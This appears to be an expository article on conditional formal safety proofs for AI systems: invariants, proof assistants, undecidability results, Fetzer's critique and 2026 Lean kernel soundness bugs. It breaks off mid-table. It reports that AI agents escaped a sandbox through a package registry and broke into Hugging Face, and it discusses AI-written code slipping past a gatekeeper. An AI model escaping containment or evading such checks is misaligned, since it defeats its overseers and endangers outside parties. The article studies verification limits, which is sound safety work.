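# Conditional safety proofs for AI systems and the evidence that real systems meet their premises

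## Background on proofs, tests and safety claims

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system satisfies a formally stated property. The model is a mathematical description of a program, circuit or control algorithm, and the property is precise enough that each behaviour of the model either meets it or breaks it. Chip designers use the method routinely. It has had fewer successes in software, though they include an operating-system kernel and a compiler. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have been trying to extend it to artificial intelligence, hoping for stronger assurance than good test results can give. Any such proof is conditional, meaning that the property holds if the proof's assumptions hold.

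### Three inputs and an answer

A verification task has three inputs: a model M of the system, a model E of its environment, and a property P. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, writes the claim at stake as

E, M ⊨ P

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies", so the line means that M, running in E, satisfies P. In one of her examples, M is the code of a device driver and E is a model of the surrounding operating system. In another, M is a self-driving car and E includes traffic, roads, pedestrians and buildings. P may be a complete description of what the system should do or a single requirement, such as keeping the car a minimum distance from other objects. Most safety claims concern a single requirement.

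*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) uses different letters for the same inputs and describes the output as YES or NO. A NO usually comes with a counterexample, an execution of the system that shows step by step how the violation occurs. Some tools also provide a proof with a YES. A counterexample does not always mean that the system is at fault. In *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, Donaldson (2026) recalls that when he was a student, such a trace indicated a bug either in the communication protocol he was studying or in the specification he had written for it.

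Engineers often deliberately make E allow everything the real surroundings can do and some things they cannot. A proof that holds for this larger set of behaviours also holds for the real ones. The drawback is false alarms, which are counterexamples that depend on something that never happens in practice.

### Safety properties

"Safety" has a narrower technical meaning in this field than in everyday use. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) divides the properties one might prove about a program into safety properties, which state that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which state that something must happen. In a railway system, for example, it is a safety property that two trains never occupy the same section of track, and a liveness property that every waiting train eventually departs.

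Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, put the distinction into exact form. They treat an execution σ as an infinite sequence of states, s₀ s₁ s₂ …, and a property P as a set of executions. A program satisfies P if all its executions belong to P. P is a safety property if the following holds for every execution σ:

if σ ∉ P, then there is some i ≥ 0 such that σᵢβ ∉ P for every β

Here σᵢ is the first i states of σ, and β is any infinite continuation. Under this definition, an execution that violates a safety property does so at an identifiable point, after which no continuation can satisfy the property. A finite run can therefore refute a safety property, but not a pure liveness property, since the train may still leave later. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

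A log of past behaviour can show that a safety claim is false but not that it is true, because the bad event may happen at the next step. Safety in this sense also need not involve harm. Alpern and Schneider count first-come-first-served service as a safety property, and a railway can satisfy the rule about track sections by never moving a train.

### Invariants

Most programs have far too many possible runs for anyone to examine one by one, and often infinitely many. The usual way to prove a safety property for all of them is to find an invariant, a statement that is true in every state that the program can reach. A small counter shows how this works:

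```
x := 0
at every tick, if the button is down:
    if x = 10 then x := 0 else x := x + 1
```

M is this program. E allows the button to be up or down at each tick, in any pattern whatever, so there are infinitely many runs. P states that x never equals 13. A suitable invariant is "x is a whole number from 0 to 10", and the proof consists of three checks:

1. The invariant holds at the start, since x is 0.
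2. Every step preserves it. If the button is up, x does not change. If the button is down and x is 10, x becomes 0. If the button is down and x lies between 0 and 9, x becomes a number between 1 and 10.
3. It excludes the bad event, since 13 is not between 0 and 10.

By induction, the invariant holds after any number of ticks, whatever the person at the button does, so three short checks are enough to prove it for infinitely many runs.

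P itself cannot serve as the invariant because it fails the second check. The value 12 satisfies "x is not 13", and one press takes it to 13. The program never reaches 12, but P does not rule 12 out, so the induction has to account for it. The proof needs what Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, calls an inductive invariant, which is a statement that remains true after any step from any state that satisfies it, including states the program can never reach. Most of the intellectual work in such proofs is finding a statement that is strong enough to pass this check and still true at the start.

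Lamport's own example in 1977 was a pair of processes that share a buffer with room for b messages, where one process puts messages in and the other takes them out. The property to prove is 0 ≤ n ≤ b, where n is the number of messages in the buffer. It means that the first process never overfills the buffer and the second never takes a message from an empty one. The proof attaches a formula to each point in each process, makes the same checks as above, and also checks that no step of one process falsifies a formula attached to the other. It assumes, without proving it, that the machine running the algorithm reads or sets a shared variable in one indivisible step, so neither process can act while the other is partway through. The counter's proof has a similar gap, because its E includes no memory faults. If a fault sets x to 12, the next press produces the forbidden 13, even though the proof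 contains no error.

### What a test settles

A test runs a system on chosen inputs and shows whether it behaves correctly on those inputs, which may be a tiny fraction of the possible ones. Dijkstra gives an example in *Notes on Structured Programming*. His university had bought a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. There are 2⁵⁴ pairs of such integers, roughly 18 million billion, and trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years, even at some tens of microseconds per multiplication. The circuit would perform a negligible fraction of those multiplications in its working life, but its users needed all 2⁵⁴ to be right because nobody knew in advance which ones would come up.

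Testing amounts to a proof when there are few enough inputs to try them all. Dijkstra concluded that in all other cases, a convincing demonstration of correctness has to reason from the mechanism's internal structure rather than treat it as a black box. The invariant proof above does this, since its second check goes through every branch of the program. Dijkstra also noted that if each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole is correct with a probability of something like pᴺ. For a hundred components at 99 per cent each, that is about 37 per cent.

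Formal methods have not replaced testing, however. Donaldson worked mainly on formal methods for about twelve years, then moved to fuzzing, which tests software with large numbers of randomly generated inputs. He moved because fuzzing worked on industrial software with millions of lines of code and found bugs that developers then fixed. He acknowledges that fuzzing gives no guarantee and that the number of bugs it finds depends as much on how reliable the software already was as on how clever the fuzzing is. A campaign that finds no bugs is therefore hard to interpret.

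A test runs the real system, with its actual compiler, libraries and hardware, and gives certainty about the few cases tested. A proof gives certainty about all cases, but only for M, which is a description of the system. Neither can replace the other, and much of the difficulty with claims of "proven" safety comes from treating a proof about M as if it covered every case of the real system.

### Proof assistants and solvers

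A proof assistant is software that checks each step of a proof written in a formal language by a person or another program. Isabelle, Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) are the best known. They can handle very intricate arguments, but someone has to supply the argument in full. Donaldson gives figures for two well-known cases. The seL4 operating-system kernel has 8,700 lines of C, and the proofs that the code matches its specification run to about 165,000 lines of Isabelle. CompCert, a verified compiler for the C language, has about 6,000 lines of compiler and 32,000 lines of correctness proof. Changes also take a lot of work. When the seL4 team added one feature to the kernel, re-verification took around a person-year. Donaldson thinks that large language models are now changing how much work formal proofs require. In his experience, the leading models of late 2025 were much better at writing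 them than earlier models, and nobody needs to trust the model that wrote a proof, because the proof assistant checks the result independently.

Solvers automate the search for the argument. A SAT solver looks for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true, and an SMT solver does the same for formulas that also contain terms such as integers and arrays. To verify a property, one asks the solver to find a violation. For the counter, a violation would be a whole number x from 0 to 10 that a single step carries outside that range. The solver proves that none exists, which completes the second check. If one tries "x is not 13" as the invariant instead, the solver returns x = 12, because a single step takes 12 to 13. A related technique, model checking, systematically explores the reachable states of a model.

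Automated proof has both mathematical and practical limits. Most interesting questions about programs with unbounded data are undecidable, which means that no algorithm answers all of them correctly. For finite models, the number of states typically grows exponentially with the number of components. In practice, small edits can also break a proof. Donaldson describes proofs that had worked before but failed or timed out after a variable was renamed or some statements were reordered, and he cites reports from Amazon Web Services that such instability delayed deployments. When a solver stops without an answer, the property it was checking may be either true or false.

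### Two senses of "certificate"

In the technical literature, a certificate is a proof object that a machine can check. For the counter, the invariant "x is a whole number from 0 to 10" would serve as one. Finding it may take days, a lucky guess or a language model, but a simple program can quickly confirm the three checks. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) builds on this asymmetry with its notion of "certificate-producing AI", in which a large AI model proposes programs or proofs and a conventional checker accepts or rejects them. Trust then depends on the specification and the checker, so the process that generated the proposal need not be reliable. The paper adds that this does not verify the AI model itself.

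In regulation and commerce, a certificate is an official statement that a product may be used. For example, an aviation authority issues one for an aircraft design and can later withdraw it. The issuer bases the certificate on test results, inspections and expert judgement, often gathered into a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use).

A conditional certificate is easily confused with evidence that a real system meets its premises, which makes the certificate seem to show more than it does. The certificate is a checkable proof that a specification holds if certain listed assumptions hold. Anyone with the checker can confirm the proof, but this does not establish whether the assumptions are true of a particular product, which is a large part of what a buyer or regulator needs to know before allowing its use.

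### What is new with AI systems

Verification has worked best when both the system M and its environment E were well understood. Seshia and colleagues point out that in most traditional applications, the system is a C program or a circuit described in a hardware language, and its interface with the environment is well defined. They list five obstacles for AI: modelling the environment, writing the specification, modelling systems that learn, building proof engines that scale, and designing systems to be correct from the outset.

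One difficulty is that a central part of the system has no written design. A programmer who writes a loop usually has some reason to think it correct, and the proof can make that reason exact. A neural network gets its behaviour from numerical parameters that training adjusts to fit data, and nobody wrote down why the resulting numbers should be right. Wing compares such a network, crudely, to a vast tangle of if-then-else statements that no human would be likely to write. M is still available in a sense, since anyone with the parameters can read them, but Dijkstra's advice to reason from the structure is hard to follow when the structure has no evident meaning. P is also hard to write. Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can specify a component that distinguishes humans from other objects in a camera image, so they propose specifying the whole system instead. For example, the rule that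 a car keeps a minimum distance from any object is easy to state and mentions no learned component. If the system goes on learning after deployment, M also changes, and someone has to extend the proof or repeat it.

The other difficulty is that the environment is open. For a car in rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to list the relevant variables, let alone every way they can behave. The old remedy of a permissive E does not work here, because letting pedestrians and drivers do anything produces so many spurious counterexamples that the analysis becomes useless. Seshia and colleagues suggest working backwards from P to find assumptions about the environment that are sufficient for it and that the system can monitor while it runs. They report success only in simple cases. For autonomous driving, they think a design that is correct by construction will be difficult, if not impossible,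 and they recommend pairing the complex component with a simpler, formally verified backup that can take over.

For the learned component alone, Wing replaces the environment with data and writes D, M ⊨ P, where D describes the data on which the network has to work, including unseen data. A traditional proof covers all inputs, but a network is only meant to work on the kinds of data that the world actually produces, so D has to specify those kinds. Wing notes that this is nearly circular, because the assumptions in D may be the same ones the developers relied on when they built M. She suggests checking D by separate means, including statistical ones, or starting with a description small enough for a person to inspect and refining it from there.

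## The argument from a checked proof to a safe system

Wing's D is one case of a general problem: every safety proof about a real machine rests on assumptions that someone has to establish separately. A conditional certificate lists those assumptions, and its proof is a derivation of the statement

A → S

in a formal theory T, meaning a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference. S is the specification, and A is the list of assumptions joined by "and". The arrow means "if … then" in the logician's sense, so the statement is false only when A is true and S is false.

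### A robot that brakes in time

Suppose a delivery robot drives along a corridor and brakes when its distance sensor reads 2.5 m. S is the statement that the robot never reaches an obstacle while it is still moving. A consists of five assumptions:

- The robot never exceeds 2 m/s.
- Once the brakes act, they slow it by at least 1 m/s².
- The brakes act within 0.2 s of the sensor reading 2.5 m.
- The sensor's reading is within 0.1 m of the true distance.
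- The obstacle stands still, and the sensor reads more than 2.5 m when the robot sets off towards it.

The proof uses school mechanics. Until the robot decides to brake, the sensor reads more than 2.5 m, so the obstacle is at least 2.4 m away, allowing for 0.1 m of sensor error. During the delay, the robot covers at most 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 m. Braking from speed v at rate a takes v²/2a, which is at most 4/2 = 2 m. The robot therefore needs at most 2.4 m to stop and has at least 2.4 m, which leaves no margin in the worst case.

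Now someone mops the corridor, and on the wet floor the brakes can slow the robot at only 0.8 m/s². Braking takes 4/1.6 = 2.5 m, and the robot still travels 0.4 m during the delay, so it needs 2.9 m to stop. The obstacle is at most 2.6 m away, so the robot hits it, at 0.8 m/s if the sensor was exactly right.

The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply on the wet floor, where one part of A is false. The engineers can prove a different theorem that assumes braking of only 0.8 m/s², but they must either have the robot start braking at 3 m or cap its speed at 1.8 m/s. The speed cap brings the total to 2.025 + 0.36 + 0.1 = 2.485 m. Both changes slow deliveries, and neither is enough on a patch of oil where braking reaches only 0.5 m/s².

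### Five premises

To conclude from a certificate that a particular robot is safe, one needs five premises:

1. A proof exists. In practice, this means that a checker has accepted a derivation of A → S.
2. The checker is sound, so it accepts only valid derivations in T.
3. T is consistent, so it never proves both a statement and its negation.
4. The definitions mean what the people relying on them intend.
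5. The real system satisfies A.

If all five hold, A → S is true and A is true of the robot, so S is true of it in the sense its owners meant. The certificate is evidence for only one of the five, that a proof exists.

A faulty checker might accept an invalid derivation, so its verdict is no evidence that the checker is sound. The proof also cannot show that the theory it is written in is consistent, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including A → S, whether or not A → S is true.

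A derivation applies rules to symbols, so its validity also does not depend on what the words mean. It would remain valid if another word replaced "obstacle" throughout. Suppose the developers defined an obstacle as anything that returns an echo to the sensor. A heavy curtain that absorbs sound would not be an obstacle under that definition, so the theorem would still hold for a robot that drives into one.

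Finally, a proof of A → S does not establish A. In the extreme case, where two of the assumptions in A contradict each other, A → S is easy to prove for any S, but no robot could satisfy A. The claim that this robot on this floor satisfies A is a bridge assumption, meaning a claim that something in the world satisfies a formal predicate. Someone has to discharge that assumption, meaning establish it so that the conclusion no longer depends on it. For a floor, this requires measurement.

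### Kang and Kim's four conditions

Kang and Kim (2026) give a similar list in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*. They name four conditions that must hold before a proof that a program P is safe guarantees anything about the deployed system. The verifier must be sound, the theory T must be consistent, and both the mathematical definitions and what they call the schema must be adequate. The schema specifies which fact in the world each symbol of the model represents, such as which channels of a deployed server count as the program's inputs. Kang and Kim also conclude that the proof depends on all four conditions and establishes none of them.

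Their theorem has no explicit premise A. Assumptions about the machine are part of the model, so any mismatch with the world counts as a fault in the schema. The conditional form splits the requirement that the model match the world into two parts. The minimum braking rate becomes a listed assumption that someone can measure, and the only remaining question is what "braking rate" and "obstacle" refer to.

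The symbols in the title describe the logical form of the two claims. Let Viol(P, x, s) mean that P, run on input x for s steps, has violated the specification. Anyone can settle this for a given x and s by running the program. P is unsafe if at least one pair x, s satisfies Viol. This is a Σ₁ statement: some case passes a finite check. P is safe if no pair does:

∀x ∀s ¬Viol(P, x, s)

This is a Π₁ statement, a claim about every case, so one exploit can refute it but a sample of tests cannot prove it. The claim that a sentence has a proof is also Σ₁, because a single proof establishes it. A mathematician looking for a proof and an attacker looking for an exploit therefore each need to find only one, while the defender has to cover every case.

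Kang and Kim illustrate this with two events of 2026. In July, agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In October, OpenAI published more than 700 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model, many with proofs in Lean. In both cases, a statistical model proposed candidates and a mechanical check accepted or rejected them. Kang and Kim prove that improving the model does not change what such a search can decide. Any search for violations that eventually stops will report "nothing found" for infinitely many unsafe programs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, adding a table of them would produce a procedure that correctly classifies every program as safe or unsafe, and no such procedure exists.

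A proof of safety avoids this difficulty because it is a finite object that someone can find by searching, yet its conclusion covers every case. T only needs to be consistent for that conclusion to be true. Suppose T proves that P is safe, but P violates the safety condition on input x₀ after s₀ steps. Running P for s₀ steps is a finite computation, and even a weak theory of arithmetic can prove the result of a finite computation. T would then prove both that P is safe and that it is not, so T would be inconsistent. The same argument applies to A → S if it states that no finite run breaks S while the assumptions have held so far, and if a finite check can tell whether they have.

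By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory strong enough for this work can prove its own consistency, so one unproved Π₁ statement always remains. Kang and Kim still count safety proofs as progress because they replace a separate unproved safety statement for each new program with a single statement shared by all proofs in T, "T is consistent", which logicians have studied for a century.

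Unlike consistency and the soundness of the verifier, the adequacy of the schema is not a mathematical claim. Kang and Kim attribute the July failure to an inadequate schema. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox. One component, a package registry from which programs download software libraries, had limited internet access. In its tests, OpenAI treated the registry as a channel for fetching packages, but the agents could also make the real registry send requests to other servers. Kang and Kim argue that a safety proof about the tested model of the sandbox would have been valid and the agents would still have escaped. Nobody had written such a proof, so this is a thought experiment, but it has the same structure as the wet floor example.

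Their definition of assurance is too strict. They call a statement "assured" only when a derivation of it is available, and they allow no degrees of assurance, so ten million passed tests give none about the next input. By that standard, nobody could be assured that the schema is adequate, because on their account people can judge its adequacy only by comparing the model with the deployed system. Such comparisons provide evidence of varying strength, and a decision to deploy has to rest partly on that evidence.

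Their companion paper, Kim and Kang (2026), *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI*, objects to learning guarantees that take a sweeping assumption about the data as an axiom. The usual assumption is that all examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution, which no finite record can establish. A conditional certificate would move this assumption from the axioms into A, where readers can see it, but they would have no more reason to believe it.

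### Whether a proof exists

Several results appear to rule out the proof itself. They go back to Turing's 1936 theorem that no procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will ever halt. Suppose a procedure D could do this. One could then write a program G that takes the code of any program, uses D to check whether that program halts when given its own code, then loops forever if D outputs yes and halts if D outputs no. Given its own code, G halts exactly when D outputs that it will not, so D is wrong about G.

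Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, applies this to AI agents. An AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper must decide from the code whether each one may run. The rule is that a program must never open the safe. A program could simulate some machine and open the safe if the simulation halts. It obeys the rule exactly when the machine never halts, so a gatekeeper that judged every such program correctly would solve the halting problem. Another of his examples searches the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. This short, readable program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved or refuted.

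Pérez-Acle also shows that for every gatekeeper there is a safe program it cannot certify. For any sound set of certification rules, one can write a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety under those rules and opens the safe if it finds one. Sound rules can never certify this program, because it would then open the safe. It therefore searches forever and never does anything unsafe. The program is only slightly longer than the rules.

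Real computers have finite memory, so the halting theorem does not strictly apply to them. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so a checker could in principle go through them all. But 300 bits give about 10⁹⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right needs on the order of 2ⁿ steps for some programs on such a machine.

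*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reports a result by Agarwal on the problem of deciding whether an AI system has a given alignment property on all its inputs. The problem is undecidable for architectures that can run any program. It is NP-hard for simple feed-forward networks, so no known method is fast in every case. The paper adds that this does not make every restricted system or property hard to verify.

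In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that nobody can build a general AI whose safety is verifiable once and for all. He argues that finite hardware does not remove the problem, because no procedure can certify a property across all possible finite configurations. He accepts that safety is decidable for one fixed configuration, though the check may take impossibly long. His main concern is a system that rewrites itself and may move to another configuration at any time. He represents self-modification as a function Φ from each program to its successor, and proves that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether Φ preserves its safety status.

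The theorem assumes that Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. A system that adopts a new version only with a valid proof that the version is safe never does this, so the theorem does not cover it. Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion that only systems that have stopped changing can have lasting certification is therefore broader than what he proves. He discusses proof requirements of this kind, but classes them as sacrifices of generality. How much generality they would sacrifice in practice is an open question.

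Let x encode an input, an output and a policy, and let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x. In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) proves that, for large enough n, a sound theory cannot prove any statement of the form "x complies with the policy, and K(x) > n". The paper infers that no verifier can certify all compliant cases of high complexity. This does not follow, because the theory may be able to prove that x complies and only be unable to prove that K(x) > n. Suppose, for example, that x is a binary string and complies exactly when its first digit is 0. Compliant strings can then have arbitrarily high complexity, but a verifier can certify each of them by checking the first digit.

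The theorems that do hold rule out a single procedure for all programs, but they still allow proofs about particular programs. Similarly, mathematicians prove theorems even though no procedure decides which mathematical sentences are provable. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) makes this argument and concludes that developers should build systems from parts with known proofs rather than build arbitrary systems and try to verify them afterwards. The paper recommends AI models that always halt, since a procedure can then decide their properties, though it notes that the procedure may find a model unsafe. Kang and Kim give similar advice and add that some programs will never have a safety proof, including all the unsafe ones and some safe ones.

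The Goldbach program shows how a system can be designed so that its safety is easy to prove. If a gate between the program and the safe rejects every request to open the safe, a three-line proof establishes that the safe stays shut, even though the conjecture remains unresolved. The proof is easy because it no longer depends on what the program is searching for. It still assumes that the program has no other way to reach the safe, and the July sandbox failed because an assumption of this kind was false.

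Systems in daily use work on the same principle. The Linux kernel runs small extension programs only if its verifier can prove them safe, and it rejects the rest, including some harmless ones. With proof-carrying code, each program comes with a proof that the recipient only has to check. Pérez-Acle shows that this strategy can succeed even though it is impossible to sort all safe programs from unsafe ones perfectly. The checker needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must accept and no forbidden ones, and it may reject safe programs that nobody needs.

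How often the obstacle arises depends on who writes the programs. In Pérez-Acle's simulations of 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6 per cent were unsafe, and running each program for 128 steps caught every unsafe one among those whose status he could determine. He concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical". These programs had at most 24 instructions, and he does not claim that deployed agents behave like them. The adversarial case is the relevant one if a capable AI system writes code to get something past the gatekeeper. Requiring a proof still works in that case, because the gatekeeper blocks any program that lacks one.

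### Fetzer's objection

A much older objection holds that no proof can be about a running program. In *Program verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer distinguished algorithms, which are logical structures that one can prove things about, from programs running on a machine, which are physical causes. People learn what physical causes do from experience, which never gives certainty. He concluded that program verification, as a completely reliable way to guarantee performance, was "not even a theoretical possibility". He was mainly arguing against Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, who had written that one could in principle work out all the consequences of executing a program from its text by deduction alone.

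Ten computer scientists, including Ardis, Basili and Gerhart, called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" in a letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (1989). They accused him of attacking a straw man, since researchers had carefully described the limits of verification in many technical papers. They also pointed out that people were already verifying compilers, operating systems and hardware as well as abstract programs. In his published reply, Fetzer said that Hoare really had made the claim, and that the same argument applies to compilers and chips because they are physical things too. He denied having called verification useless, but objected to people pursuing it in the belief that it can guarantee how a program will perform.

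Barwise's *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* reviewed the dispute for mathematicians in 1989 and described two more careful replies. Bevier, Smith and Young argued that if one models a computer down to its logic gates, the remaining gap between the mathematics and the machine is too small to matter. They admitted that a physical gate does not always behave like its mathematical counterpart, but argued that anyone who rejects the model for that reason would have to reject physics as well. They regarded verification as a science that makes very accurate predictions. Dobson and Randell thought the field had oversold itself, and that a correctness proof is evidence that a program will run correctly because it excludes certain kinds of error.

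Barwise noticed that none of these defenders claimed to have a mathematical proof about a physical computer, and he thought they had given up mathematics too readily. In his view, verification is ordinary applied mathematics. Its theorems are about a model, and they carry over to the world if the model fits, though the fit usually can't be proved mathematically. He called the mistake of taking a model for the thing it models the "Fallacy of Identification", and he thought people in program verification sometimes made it. He also thought models of computers fit better than most, because people build computers and understand how they work.

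Ladkin (2019) replies much more briefly in *Fetzer*, a post to a mailing list on system safety. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification. If the specification is logically equivalent to "true", every program meets it, including one running on real hardware, and the proof takes one line. This refutes the claim that verification is always impossible, but only by using a specification that rules nothing out. If the specification forbids a physical event, such as a collision, the proof needs premises about physical things such as brakes and floors.

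Fetzer was right that nobody can deduce those premises, so it is a mistake to present a proof as a guarantee about a machine. The proof of A → S still stands, because it does not depend on A being true. The remaining dispute is about how well people can support A by other means, which varies from one premise to another. The defence by Bevier, Smith and Young is convincing for logic gates, because manufacturers design and test them to behave like Boolean functions. It is less convincing for the robot, because most of the uncertainty comes from the wet corridor, which nobody designed to match a model.

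### What the conditional form gains

Without a proof, the robot might hit something for many reasons, including a combination of speed, delay and sensor error that nobody tested. The proof covers every combination within the limits, so engineers can check each limit separately instead of trying every combination. Doubts about the premises that the certificate leaves open at worst add up. If each of the last four premises has at most a 1 per cent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is at most 4 per cent, whether or not the premises are independent. Many proofs rely on the same checker and logic, so confirming that the checker is sound and the logic is consistent benefits every system that relies on them, but the braking rate has to be measured again for each robot and each kind of floor.

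A formal derivation can also expose forgotten assumptions. If the engineers leave out the assumption that the obstacle stands still, the proof fails, because an obstacle moving towards the robot can use up the 2.4 m. In an informal argument, the omission might go unnoticed. However, a formal model can hide the same assumption in its definitions. If the model represents the obstacle's position as a fixed number, the proof succeeds without listing the assumption in A, and a reader who studies only A will miss it.

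When a system with a certificate fails, investigators have a short list of premises to check. If the robot hits an obstacle while moving, S is false, so at least one premise must be false too. The theorem does not show which premise is false, and more than one may be. The investigators can measure the braking rate on the wet floor, read the delay from the robot's log and test the sensor against a tape measure. If every item in A turns out to be true, they would have to suspect the definitions, the checker or the logic. A record without failures does not show that the premises are true. The robot could cross the wet floor every day for a month without meeting an obstacle, even if the assumption about its brakes was false the whole time.

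## The trusted base

Two of the five premises, a sound checker and a consistent logic, concern the tools behind the proof. A proof about software also depends on the compiler that translates the program and the computer that runs it. The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for a proof to count but has not itself been proved correct. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of formally verified software, traces the idea to Rushby's 1981 work on computer security. If a system's security depends on only some of its parts, engineers can concentrate their scrutiny on those.

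### What a fault in each part would do

Suppose the robot's braking program comes with a proof, written in Lean, that it orders full braking whenever the sensor reads 2.5 m or less. Five parts could let the robot's owners down:

- The proof checker might accept an invalid derivation, so the program could contain a branch that never brakes.
- The logic might be inconsistent. Even a perfect checker would then accept a proof that the program always brakes, whether or not it does.
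- The compiler might translate the program wrongly. The theorem would be true of the source code, but the machine code would do something else.
- The runtime, which is the support code that allocates memory and reads files while a program runs, might crash the program or overwrite the stored sensor reading.
- The hardware might flip a single bit and turn a stored 2 into a 6.

If the proof checker has a bug or its logic is inconsistent, the theorem may be false. If the robot's compiler, runtime or hardware has a fault, the robot may not behave as proved, even though the theorem is still true. The checker also depends on a compiler, runtime and hardware, and faults in those can make it accept a false theorem.

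Engineers have good remedies for random hardware faults. *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Verification Part 3* mentions memory that detects and corrects errors, and duplicate computers that compare results, as on crewed spacecraft. Deliberate faults are harder to exclude. Max, a security practitioner who co-wrote *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, cites Rowhammer, an attack that uses the physics of memory chips to change data the attacker has no permission to access.

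Additional checkers don't protect against an inconsistent logic, because every correct checker will accept a contradiction that the rules allow. In 1902, Bertrand Russell wrote to Gottlob Frege about such a contradiction in the logic on which Frege had based arithmetic. Gödel's theorem rules out proving a theory's consistency from inside the theory, so logicians prove it relative to a stronger one. Lean's type theory has had such a proof since 2019, but the proof covers the theory as mathematicians wrote it down. Thomas, a Lean programmer and Max's co-author, would like a full specification of what Lean now implements, because the logic is currently defined only implicitly, as "whatever the kernel accepts".

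### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, every expression has a type. A proposition is a type, and a proof of it is an expression of that type, so a small program called the kernel can check proofs by checking types. Much larger programs help people write proofs, but nobody needs to trust them as long as the kernel checks what they produce. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), an account of a large collaborative project in mathematics, defines a soundness bug as a kernel bug that allows proofs of false statements. In practice, such a bug yields a proof of the proposition called False, from which every other statement follows. The paper describes these bugs as rare but real.

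A Lean file can also contain programs that run while Lean processes it. These programs can pass expressions directly to the kernel or tamper with the process in which the kernel runs. A file can also add its own axioms, and with suitable axioms anything is provable. Kang and Kim rule out added axioms by requiring that the formal system be fixed before anyone chooses the statement to prove. For proofs from untrusted sources, Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator. It runs the file in a sandbox, exports the finished proof as plain data, and checks it against a trusted copy of the theorem and a short list of permitted axioms.

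### The Lean bugs of 2026

On 22 July 2026, version 4.32.1 of Lean fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. According to the release notes (Lean, 2026), a malicious program in the same process as the kernel could use the bug to get any theorem accepted. Such a program already had more direct ways to do this, and the bug did not affect comparator.

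Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture states that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Lean accepted the disproof, but it was wrong and exploited a bug that Kumar knew about. He used the stunt to help launch his company, which relies on a different, verified proof checker. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a small proof of False and reported it. The Lean team had a fix an hour later and released it as version 4.32.2.

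The bug concerned data types that use other data types in their definitions, such as a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel rewrites such a definition into a simpler one before checking it. If the inner type had a parameter that none of its values used, the parameter disappeared in the rewriting and the kernel never checked it. Kumar's file had an ill-formed expression in that position. According to Lean's own notes, the bug worked even against comparator.

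The file also passed nanoda, an independent Lean kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. According to the Lean team's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, nanoda did check the parameter that the official kernel skipped, but the copy used was a week old and had an unrelated bug that made it wrongly accept the expression in that place. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and a fix had come out a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner of the Lean team suggested that both bugs were found in the same month because models strong enough to find them had become available.

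Lean 4.33.0 followed on 10 August with twelve kernel changes. Lean's developers classed five of them as fixes for soundness bugs, including the two from July. Comparator was vulnerable to the Collatz bug and to another of the five, in how the kernel recognises propositions, unless its users also ran an external checker such as nanoda.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used the company's internal models to find three more ways to prove False. Lean 4.33.1, released on 21 August, fixes them, and version 4.34.0, released on 14 September, includes the same fixes.

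One route used the kernel's test for whether two expressions are equal. By design, the test doesn't confirm every true equality, so it may confirm that a equals b and that b equals c but not that a equals c. The kernel stored its results in groups, however, and once it had the first two, it also confirmed the third. The same question could therefore get different answers at different times, and an OpenAI agent built two separate exploits from this inconsistency.

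Another route was to extract data from proofs. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so it must block such extraction. Otherwise, one could take 0 from one proof and 1 from an "equal" one and conclude that 0 = 1. For certain malformed expressions, the kernel misclassified a proposition as a non-proposition and skipped this safeguard.

The remaining route was in the runtime, which counts the references to each object in memory so that it can free the object when the count reaches zero. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, a file could overflow this 32-bit counter, corrupt the kernel's memory and obtain a proof of False. Version 4.33.1 also stopped using old releases of GMP, a library for arithmetic on very large numbers, because their bugs could lead the kernel to wrong results.

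The two best-known independent kernels differed in how well they handled these faults. One of them is Lean4Lean, which Carneiro (2024) presented as the first complete alternative to the official Lean 4 kernel. It is written in Lean, runs 20 to 50 per cent slower than the official one, and can check the whole of Lean's main mathematics library.

| Fault | nanoda | Lean4Lean |
|---|---|---|
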